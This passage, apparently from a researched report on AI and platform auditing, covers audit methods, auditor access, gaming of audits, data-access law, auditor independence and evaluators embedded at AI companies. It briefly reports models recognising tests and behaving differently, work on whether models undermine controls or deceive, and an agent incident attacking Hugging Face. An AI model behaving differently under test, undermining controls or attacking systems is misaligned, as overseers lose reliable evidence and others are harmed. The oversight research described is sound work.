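Auditors have similar freedom when they choose groups and metrics. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) treats searching for favourable results within a single metric as a form of p-hacking, which standard statistical corrections can address. Switching to another metric after seeing the results is harder to control, because common metrics conflict and each has a reasonable justification.

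One remedy is preregistration, in which auditors publish a dated plan before they see any results. The plan specifies the data, groups, metric, cut-off and sample size. Black and colleagues recommend preregistering fairness tests and keeping a record of every analysis. Auditors can amend the plan as long as they date and explain each change. Mosnar's team would have needed to do this, because they had to adapt their bots whenever TikTok changed. Auditors can also report unexpected findings as exploratory.

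Another remedy is to run every defensible analysis and report all the results. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes this method, called multiverse analysis, to prevent fairness hacking. With three metrics, four cut-offs and two ways of handling missing data, an auditor would report 24 results. If the tool failed in 20 of them, nobody could credibly publish only the four passes. However, the share of passes isn't a probability, because all the analyses use the same data. Someone also still has to decide which analyses are defensible.

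### Sharing materials and repeating audits

Sharing code helps, but it is often not enough. Wang and colleagues asked human teams to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 machine-learning papers that had released code. The teams got compatible numbers for 70%. For another 13%, the code ran but gave incompatible numbers, and for a further 13%, it would not run because files were missing or the code was faulty.

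The researchers then gave AI agents the 1,029 results that people had reproduced. The agents reproduced 76.4% of them when they had only the original code, and 92.6% when they also had repaired code, a working software setup, scripts to launch each experiment and a guide explaining the choices made. Such agents could greatly reduce the labour of rerunning an audit. Audits of live platforms will be harder for them to rerun, though, because these experiments used fixed data and involved no bans or changing web pages.

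Even when auditors have the complete code, they need to record which version they examined. In their code audit of X, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tied every claim to one permanently archived version so that others can inspect the same lines. They also point out that outsiders cannot confirm that a platform actually runs the code it publishes.

Auditors should save the system's outputs as well. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that the researchers Johnson and Obradovich could not resubmit the prompts from their own study after OpenAI withdrew the model. Saved outputs let others check the counting and try different metrics, but cannot show what the model would have produced on another day. Records donated by real users may need to stay in a secure archive.

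None of these measures keeps a finding current, so Mosnar and colleagues call for regular audits instead of single ones. Researchers at the same institute have since shown a way to make regular audits cheaper. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, they used AI models to label 7,095 videos that TikTok showed to three pairs of accounts over ten days. If such labels come from a commercial model, an unannounced update to the model could look like a change in TikTok. Auditors can guard against this by relabelling some old videos in each audit.

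### Which countries and languages get audited

Researchers should also test a result in other countries, where the same algorithm can behave differently because the available content differs. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 academic audits of online platforms and found that researchers rarely do this. The United States featured in 100 of the studies, and Germany, the next most common country, featured in 24. Of the 176 studies, 132 examined content in English, 15 in German and 5 in Mandarin Chinese. None focused on Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers.

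The review searched for papers in English, but similar searches in six other languages found no further studies of this kind. Some of the 176 studies covered unspecified mixtures of countries or languages, so the counts may be slightly low. These gaps are far too small to explain the imbalance.

The choice of groups is also narrow. Of the 38 studies that examined gender, 32 treated it as having only two categories, and 11 of the 17 that examined race looked only at the United States. Translating an American test into Hindi would not be enough to audit a system in Delhi, because American racial categories may not describe the main forms of discrimination there, and an auditor might need to study caste or religion.

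### What a report needs to contain

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that use language models, covering the exact version, how the researchers accessed it, whether it is due for retirement, what they will do when it goes, and the cost. A report on an AI audit needs those details and several more:

- **System:** the exact version, dates of testing, country, settings, and whether the auditor used an app, a website or a programming interface.
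- **Plan:** the criterion, groups, metrics, cut-offs and sample size chosen in advance, with dated changes.
- **Inputs:** every prompt, CV or bot instruction, including details such as viewing times.
- **Missing data:** failed requests, banned accounts, exclusions and the reasons for them.
- **Noise floor:** results from identical repeats, and from several wordings if the system takes text.
- **Delivery check:** evidence that the system registered the auditor's actions.
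- **Outputs:** the raw responses with times, or a secure archive that other researchers can apply to use.
- **Analysis:** working code, its software setup, a guide, and the results of every analysis the auditor ran.
- **Retirement plan:** what others can still check once the system is gone.

Much of this takes little effort to record during the audit, but reports often leave out even basic items. New York City's hiring audits, discussed later, are an example.

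Companies and some auditors may object that publishing the full test makes it easy to game. A developer could train a hiring model to treat the published CVs equally without changing how it treats other applicants. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this risk for any fixed set of tests. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to unpublished ones, though they expect this only to reduce the problem.

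An auditor could write 1,000 pairs of CVs by one procedure, publish the procedure and a random 700 pairs, and leave the other 300 with a trusted body. A second team could use the published pairs to check the method and apply to use the rest. If the tool showed a gap of 1 percentage point on the published pairs and 6 points on the hidden ones, and chance could not explain the difference, the developer had probably tuned it to the published pairs. A company can log whatever an auditor submits to its system, so once the hidden pairs had been used, the auditor would need to write new ones by the same procedure.

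## How much access does an auditor need, and can the result be gamed?

The access an auditor needs depends on what they are trying to find out. Someone with an ordinary login can send a hiring tool pairs of CVs and compare the scores, but cannot learn why the scores differ or whether real applicants get the same treatment. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors of advanced AI systems have usually had too little access, and that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing how much access the auditor had.

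### Levels of access

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* adds the system's code, its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) and its internal workings. *Grey-box access* gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. *Outside-the-box access* covers what surrounds the system: documents, training data, the developer's own test results and help from its staff. Casper and colleagues classify source code as outside-the-box access, but here it counts as white-box access.

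Records of what happened to people are a further kind of evidence, and an auditor may need them whatever the access to the model.

| Access | Questions it can answer about a hiring tool | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the same CV score lower under a woman's name? | Why does it, and what happens with CVs nobody tried? |
| White-box | Which part of the system produces the gap? | How do employers use the scores? |
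| Outside-the-box | What did the developer train the tool to predict, and from whose records? | How does the finished tool behave? |
| Outcome records | Who got interviews and jobs? | Did the tool cause the difference? |

The main argument for white-box access is that black-box tests can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare conversations, and a clean result covers only the conversations tried. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether a simple classifier can predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues suggest that if it can't, there is stronger evidence that the model will not pander. But the classifier might fail because it is too weak, and even if it succeeds, the model may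 not use that information in its answers.

Some questions can't be answered from outputs. Diakopoulos gives the example of whether further training would undo a language model's safeguards, which an auditor can test only by retraining the model. Documents can reveal a risky design choice before it does damage. Around 2017, according to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, one of Facebook's ranking formulas gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". It was 2019 before the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have questioned it earlier.

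An auditor cannot establish how a finished model behaves from a formula or a training dataset, because developers can build very different models from the same data. Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access to the finished model as the minimum for any audit, with further access where the audit's question requires it.

### When outcomes matter more than weights

For many social harms, outcome records are more useful than a model's internals. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from selection rates alone. Cen and Alur doubt that checking this ratio under New York's hiring law requires more than black-box access, provided the auditor knows who applies. Obermeyer's team found the bias in the American health software from its scores and patients' records, without the weights. Amsterdam had complete access to its welfare model, but the bias still reversed when the city used the model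 on new applicants.

Google took this argument much further when it lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, and it is too broad because it ignores questions about causes and rare failures. But an auditor who wants to know whether women get fewer interviews should ask for the interview records first.

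How many records a company hands over may depend on whether the auditor presumes that its tool complies. Suppose the tool must select men and women at rates within 5 percentage points of each other. The company supplies records for 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selected 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The gap is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. An auditor who presumes compliance would pass the tool, because the true gap could easily be under 5 points. An auditor who presumes non-compliance would fail it, because the true gap could also be well over 5. Cen and Alur point out that a presumption of compliance gives companies a reason to release as little as possible, while the opposite presumption gives them a reason to release more. With 10,000 records for each group, the margin would be about 1.4 points and the presumption would hardly matter.

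### Reading X's code backwards

X has published much of the code behind its For You timeline, first in 2023 and again in a large update in 2025. In an audit released in November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer tested how much an outsider can learn from the 2025 version.

The code runs to roughly 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so they listed the components that X had described as live or recently changed. Starting from the code that assembles the timeline, they traced each component back to whatever supplied it, and set aside any code that the current timeline never calls. Each trace ended either inside the published code or at something X had withheld. They then sorted the components into four classes.

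| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its settings | The ranking system drops posts over 48 hours old |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the settings in use | A factor lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A request to another component and the form of its reply | X's language model, Grok, labels posts as spam or low quality |
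| IV. Opaque | Only a name | An internal table lists "evergreen" posts |

Bekavac and Mayer traced how X's published code would score an imaginary reply by a paying subscriber for a user who doesn't follow that person. With the default settings, the code multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow its author and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the original score. But a reader of the code can't calculate the original score, because it depends on a model that X has not released. The model predicts likes, replies and other reactions, which the system combines using 30 weights. These are all set to zero by default in the published code, and X supplies the real values elsewhere.

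The audit found 13 such dead ends, where live code depends on something X withheld. The withheld items include two ranking models, the instructions given to Grok, the definitions of Grok's labels, and the switches that determine which components run at all. One dead end leaves it unclear whether users can buy reach. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other users. Those boosts no longer run in the 2025 code, but the ranking model still receives the author's subscriber status, and nobody outside X can tell how much difference that makes.

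The release also contained 36 references to missing settings in old code that the timeline no longer uses. An audit that didn't check which code was live would have reported them as current secrets.

Even a complete release would not prove that X's servers run the published code with the published settings. Users see only finished timelines, which many programs could produce. In March 2023 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release. In January 2026 X separately published a rewritten version, which the audit did not cover.

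Auditors can still use the dead ends as a list of precise questions. A researcher with a legal right to data could ask X to score matched posts with the author's subscriber status switched on and then off. This paired test, run inside the company, would settle much of the question about paid reach. X may have good reasons to withhold some items, such as the exact thresholds of a spam filter, which spammers could exploit. But Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot judge from the release which omissions are justified.

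### What a limited number of queries can guarantee

An organisation may behave differently when it knows someone is testing it. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, which met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulators generally have to tell a platform about an audit in advance.

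An AI system can behave differently in an audit than in ordinary use without any deceit. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that consumer apps and the corresponding programming interfaces (APIs) displayed different sources, so results from the API applied only to the API. Models can also recognise a test without anyone having planned it, as most models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study did. Whatever the reason for the difference, the auditor may have measured something other than what users get.

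Theorists have worked out what an auditor can establish from a limited number of queries. The CV tool described earlier forwarded 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, a gap of 3 percentage points. If an auditor checks 200 men and 200 women at random, and the tool's answers are genuine, the estimated gap will usually be within about 8 points of the true one. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many cases, however complicated the model is. Random queries can therefore give a good estimate of an average, such as a selection rate, for a defined group of people at the time of the test.

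Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, want the estimate to stay accurate even if the company later changes its model. They assume the company can change any decision except the answers it has already given, because the auditor could ask the same questions again. They show that this stronger guarantee can require many more queries than a simple estimate.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room for change remains. In the worst case, the gap can grow by at least

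(N − B) ÷ s

where N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if reversed, B is the number of decisions the auditor checked, and s is the size of the larger group. When B exceeds N, the formula gives no guaranteed growth. In the example, N is 970, because reversing the decision on any of the 700 rejected men or 270 selected women would widen the gap. If the auditor checks 400 of those 970 cases, the gap can grow by (970 − 400) ÷ 1,000 = 0.57, from 3 points to 60, without contradicting a single answer. An auditor who chose the 400 at random from all applicants would leave even more room.

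An employer is unlikely to use a tool that changed so absurdly. The formula assumes that the company can alter every unchecked decision. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary models, the possible changes were consistently smaller than the formula's figure. Checking more cases reduced the possible changes but did not eliminate them.

Choosing questions carefully helps an auditor when the model is simple. If a tool adds up points for a few facts about each applicant, its result for one person limits what its results for others could be. But Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling, because the answer to one question doesn't limit the answers to the others. In their experiments with common models, the more flexible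 ones also tended to be harder to audit robustly. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

Queries alone cannot rule out rare failures or prove that the answers are genuine. Black-box results are faithful to how an AI system would behave in practice only if the auditor is querying the deployed system. Cen and Alur write that this faithfulness is guaranteed, but they acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that ensuring the auditor is querying the deployed system is a separate problem.

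### Checking that the tested system is the real one

The simplest countermeasure is not to announce the test. An auditor who uses ordinary accounts gives the company no special reason to treat the queries differently. Unannounced tests are narrow, because an auditor can't inspect a company's documents or servers without its knowledge. They work best after an announced inspection, when the auditor can repeat some of the same tests weeks later as an ordinary user.

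An auditor can also test a platform on cases with known right answers, such as posts that any sound moderation system would allow. If the platform's answers are implausible, it may be giving the auditor special treatment. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this check fails if the platform knows what the auditor expects, so public test data provide no protection. Keeping the cases private limits how much unfairness a platform can hide, but the platform may still hide some. The method suits moderation better than hiring, where an auditor seldom knows which applicants would have done the job well.

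Donated user data provide a more direct comparison. If applicants give an auditor their CVs and the decisions they received, the auditor can submit the same CVs through the official test interface and check whether the decisions match. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows why a second source matters. If a company controls the only source and its answers meet the fairness threshold, no number of queries to that source can reveal that the answers misrepresent the system.

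The second source doesn't have to be perfect. The researchers simulated an audit in which the auditor had to guess people's gender from their first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Even if the company were honest, wrong guesses would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor should be suspicious only of a count well above that. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the simulated auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. The auditor must get the expected error rate from somewhere other than the company, or the check becomes worthless. Real comparisons would be noisier, because the tool may have changed since the donors applied and some systems answer identical requests differently, and the auditor would need to measure that noise first.

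Cryptography could give stronger evidence that the deployed model is the one that was audited. The company publishes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the parameters. The auditor tests the model that matches this fingerprint. Later, each decision comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically, without revealing the model, that the fingerprinted model produced the decision. An applicant or regulator could then check that the decision came from the audited model.

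Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that current regulation does not support such proofs. The proofs also take a lot of computation for large models, and they cover only the part of the system included in the proof. If a recruiter overrides the score or another program filters the CVs first, the outcome may be unfair even though the proof is valid. A proof also can't show that the audited model was fair.

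### A legal right to data

Auditors can make few of these comparisons unless the law helps them get data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines, defined as those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections, children or fundamental rights. (The Act's Article 37 separately requires yearly audits, which a later section covers.)

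About 25 services now fall under these rules, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. They include ChatGPT, which the European Commission has classed as a search engine. ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit have until the end of December 2026 to meet their additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

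Researchers' experience with Article 40 has been mixed so far. Weller described it as helpful but not a perfect solution. Neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering only anonymised totals and predefined datasets. Totals might show how many users saw a post, but an auditor needs individual records to see how one person's feed changed over a month. It is also unsettled whether researchers can obtain source code. Bekavac and Mayer find nothing in the Act that excludes it, but the Act doesn't name it either.

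The Commission has shown some willingness to enforce the rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one concerning researchers' access to data. But a company might prefer to pay a fine rather than provide the data.

Elsewhere, access has become harder to get. X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that without better access, British researchers cannot establish whether new protections for teenagers work. Boutopoulou is not a neutral observer, since she belongs to the research team of a publicly funded taskforce on the subject, but it is hard to see how outsiders could evaluate the protections without data.

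### Researchers who go ahead without permission

Researchers who can't get official access often collect data themselves, which may break a platform's terms of service. They can scrape public pages or use undocumented APIs, which the company meant only for its own site's pages. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) warns that undocumented APIs have significant legal and scientific downsides.

The most common penalty is an account ban, which can end an audit as effectively as a lawsuit and costs the platform less. TikTok banned 20 of the bots that Mosnar and colleagues used. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

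Criminal liability has become less of a worry for auditors in the United States. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case brought by researchers, a federal court held in 2020 that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the federal anti-hacking law. Companies can still sue for breach of contract or close researchers' accounts.

Some AI researchers have proposed a *safe harbour* for people who test systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules, such as protecting personal data and reporting dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. Companies may object that attackers would pose as researchers, but an independent body could largely address this by vetting applicants and hearing appeals against bans. A more basic weakness is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise after an embarrassing finding, so a legal right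 would be more dependable.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some things from auditors. A rival could copy a leaked model, and a criminal could misuse it. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure the most valuable intellectual property, which is a good reason not to demand it for an audit that needs only selection rates.

When an auditor does need to see inside a system, secure arrangements can greatly reduce the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues describe several. The company can let auditors run tests on a model's internals remotely without letting them copy its parameters. It can give them a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. Or it can admit them to a secure room on its premises, as nuclear operators admit international inspectors. (Some AI developers now let outside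 evaluators work inside the company, as the next section discusses.) Confidentiality contracts and penalties for leaks already protect clients' secrets in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit them.

The arrangements differ in how well they prevent gaming. If the company runs the auditor's tests itself, the auditor has to trust that the company used the real model. An auditor in a secure room can check more, but still needs outside evidence, such as donated records, to confirm that users get the same system. Remote access is also technically difficult, since some internal data could let an auditor reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests, so that neither the company nor the auditor decides alone.

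Privacy is often the harder problem in audits for social impact, because the most useful evidence is about people. To check for discrimination, an auditor may need to know applicants' race, health or religion, but the company may not hold this data and applicants may not want to share it. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) encourage platforms to minimise the personal data they process, partly because this can reduce the risks their services create. A company that follows this advice may have little data that an auditor could use to compare groups.

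A secure research environment can ease this conflict too. The auditor analyses individual records inside it and takes out only group totals, which are first checked to make sure no group is small enough to identify anyone. Applicants can give their race or religion directly to the body that runs the environment, so the employer never sees it. The body can also keep the records for a second team to re-examine. This protects applicants better than sending copies of the records to every research group that asks, and it gives the auditor more data than the totals a company might choose to publish.

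## What makes an auditor independent?

An auditor with a sound method and full access may still report what the client wants to hear. Lawmakers and companies often promise "independent" audits, but an auditor can be independent in some ways and not in others. Independence depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls access, who decides what to publish, and what other business the auditor does with the client.

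### How a client can influence a finding

A company's choice of auditor can bias the finding even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors, using slightly different but defensible methods, would report impact ratios of 0.74, 0.76, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82 for the same hiring tool. If the auditor were chosen at random, the tool would have a two-in-five chance of passing the four-fifths test, but a company that knows the auditors' habits can choose one who will pass it. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) review research on audits in fields from finance to food safety, and report a similar problem in vehicle inspections, where car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones.

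Being paid by the client gives an auditor a reason to keep the client happy. An auditor who charges $50,000 a year and hopes to stay for ten years has $500,000 at stake, which is a strong reason to interpret a borderline result in the client's favor. This incentive exists even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, as long as the client can hire a different auditor next year.

A narrow scope can make a report misleading even if everything in it is true. Raji and colleagues describe an audit by the consultancy ORCAA of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. ORCAA reviewed the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask.

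A company that controls an auditor's access can choose what evidence the auditor sees. One analysis found that inspections by the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened information and interviews beforehand.

When companies control publication, the public record can be misleading even if every report is accurate. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 fail. If half of those that fail keep their reports secret, the public sees 85 reports with 15 failures, a failure rate of 18% instead of 30%. HireVue published its audit but required readers to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

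Finally, an auditor may go easy on a client to protect other business. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. The evidence on such conflicts is mixed. One study in the review found that the prospect of selling other services could lower the quality of statutory audits but did not affect expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

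Much of this research compares audits that companies arranged for themselves. Companies with something to hide may seek out lenient auditors, so it is hard to tell how much a conflict of interest changes what a given auditor reports. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment on industrial pollution.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The scheme had most of the usual safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike them off for false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some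 auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

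Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. Under the new system, the rate of false passes was 23 percentage points lower, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

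About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty factories under the old system accounted for part of this gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the gap fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

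However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, from 57%, and that rise could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain why it was so small. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and they made nearly all of the reductions.

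Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if no one re-checked them, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors were not randomly assigned.

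### How far the lessons apply to AI

The Gujarat system would be easiest to copy for AI audits that produce a numerical result. A city could assign auditors to hiring tools at random, pay them from a levy on vendors, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the paired tests on the same version of each tool. The second team would need to know how much a tool's results vary when the same test is repeated, or it might accuse an honest auditor of inventing results.

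The Gujarat system would be harder to copy for judgements, such as whether a developer has adequate safeguards. Engineers there could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same equipment, but two competent teams could read the same safety documents and honestly disagree.

A more modest remedy, used in financial auditing, leaves companies free to choose and pay their auditors. After Enron's collapse, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Raji and colleagues cite research in which auditors subject to inspection did better work than auditors the board was not allowed to inspect. The inspections also drove some weaker firms out of the market.

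The same law requires audit firms to rotate the partner in charge of each client, but the evidence for rotation is mixed. A study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. However, auditors learn a client's systems over time, and a new auditor at a large platform might need months to understand its advertising data.

Raji and colleagues recommend an oversight board for AI auditors and a register of audit results. They also recommend that either a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay them. They acknowledge that their review is selective and mainly American, and that the conditions may interact. For example, better access may improve an audit only if the auditor is free to report what they find. Unlike the PCAOB, an AI oversight board would also lack settled auditing standards to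 hold auditors to.

### What current rules require

New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, and the EU's Digital Services Act both require independent auditors, but under both laws the company chooses and pays them. New York's rules disqualify anyone who helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a material financial interest in either. The EU's rules go further, barring auditors from selling the platform other services related to the audit in the year before or after it, and from accepting a fee that depends on the result.

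In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue.

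The yearly audits begin in 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must check the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance with the law, have technical expertise, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards". AI auditing does not yet have such standards. The law calls the auditor an independent third party, but it is a contracted auditor because the developer hires it.

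Other states have focused first on the auditors. Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised lawmakers on some of the bills, describes two 2026 California laws in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One asks a state agency to convene groups that will draw up standards for auditors. The other creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. A ban on unregistered auditors could do harm if a state defined audits broadly enough to include work by unpaid outsiders. Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements, for example, might then have needed official permission.

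### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some frontier developers have invited outside evaluators to work on their premises. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave workspace, equipment and access to internal tools to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architectures, and METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and readers of Accenture's findings would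 need to know what other business the two companies do together.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much broader power than the one it announced for the embedded team. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions and described what was missing, so readers know about the gaps but cannot check the reasoning.

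METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish their own findings, but the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allow the company to redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and is allowed to explain publicly the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that examines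 OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

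The table compares the five arrangements. In all of them, the audited organisation chooses the auditor.

| Arrangement | Money and other ties | Scope and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor pays; auditor must have no role in the tool and no material financial interest | City rules set the calculations; the company usually supplies the data | Employer publishes a summary |
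| EU Digital Services Act | Platform pays; limits on other services, and no more than ten years in a row | The Act's duties; platform must give access to relevant data and premises | Platform publishes the report but may remove confidential parts |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer hires an "independent third party" | Compliance with the Act and internal controls; the Act has rules on access | The Act has rules on publication |
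| METR at Anthropic | No equity; no financial or operational dependence | Risks, incidents and safety practices; access similar to an employee's | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods | Scope agreed for each assessor; work on site | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and request delays |

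The two company arrangements mainly concern safety risks, not social impact. Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, and METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Neither project would reveal whether a model gives lower scores to women's CVs. An auditor with similar access could test for this, but only if the audit's scope included it. The Illinois law also focuses on catastrophic risks, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*.

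### Working closely or keeping a distance

The case for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that outsiders start too late and have too little access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot test by querying the model. Apollo Research carries out embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument is good. It also applies to social impact, since an auditor inside a hiring-software company might learn that its sales staff advise clients to use a stricter cut-off than the one in the published audit.

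Auditors who work alongside a company's staff may come to share its views, which would make them less independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

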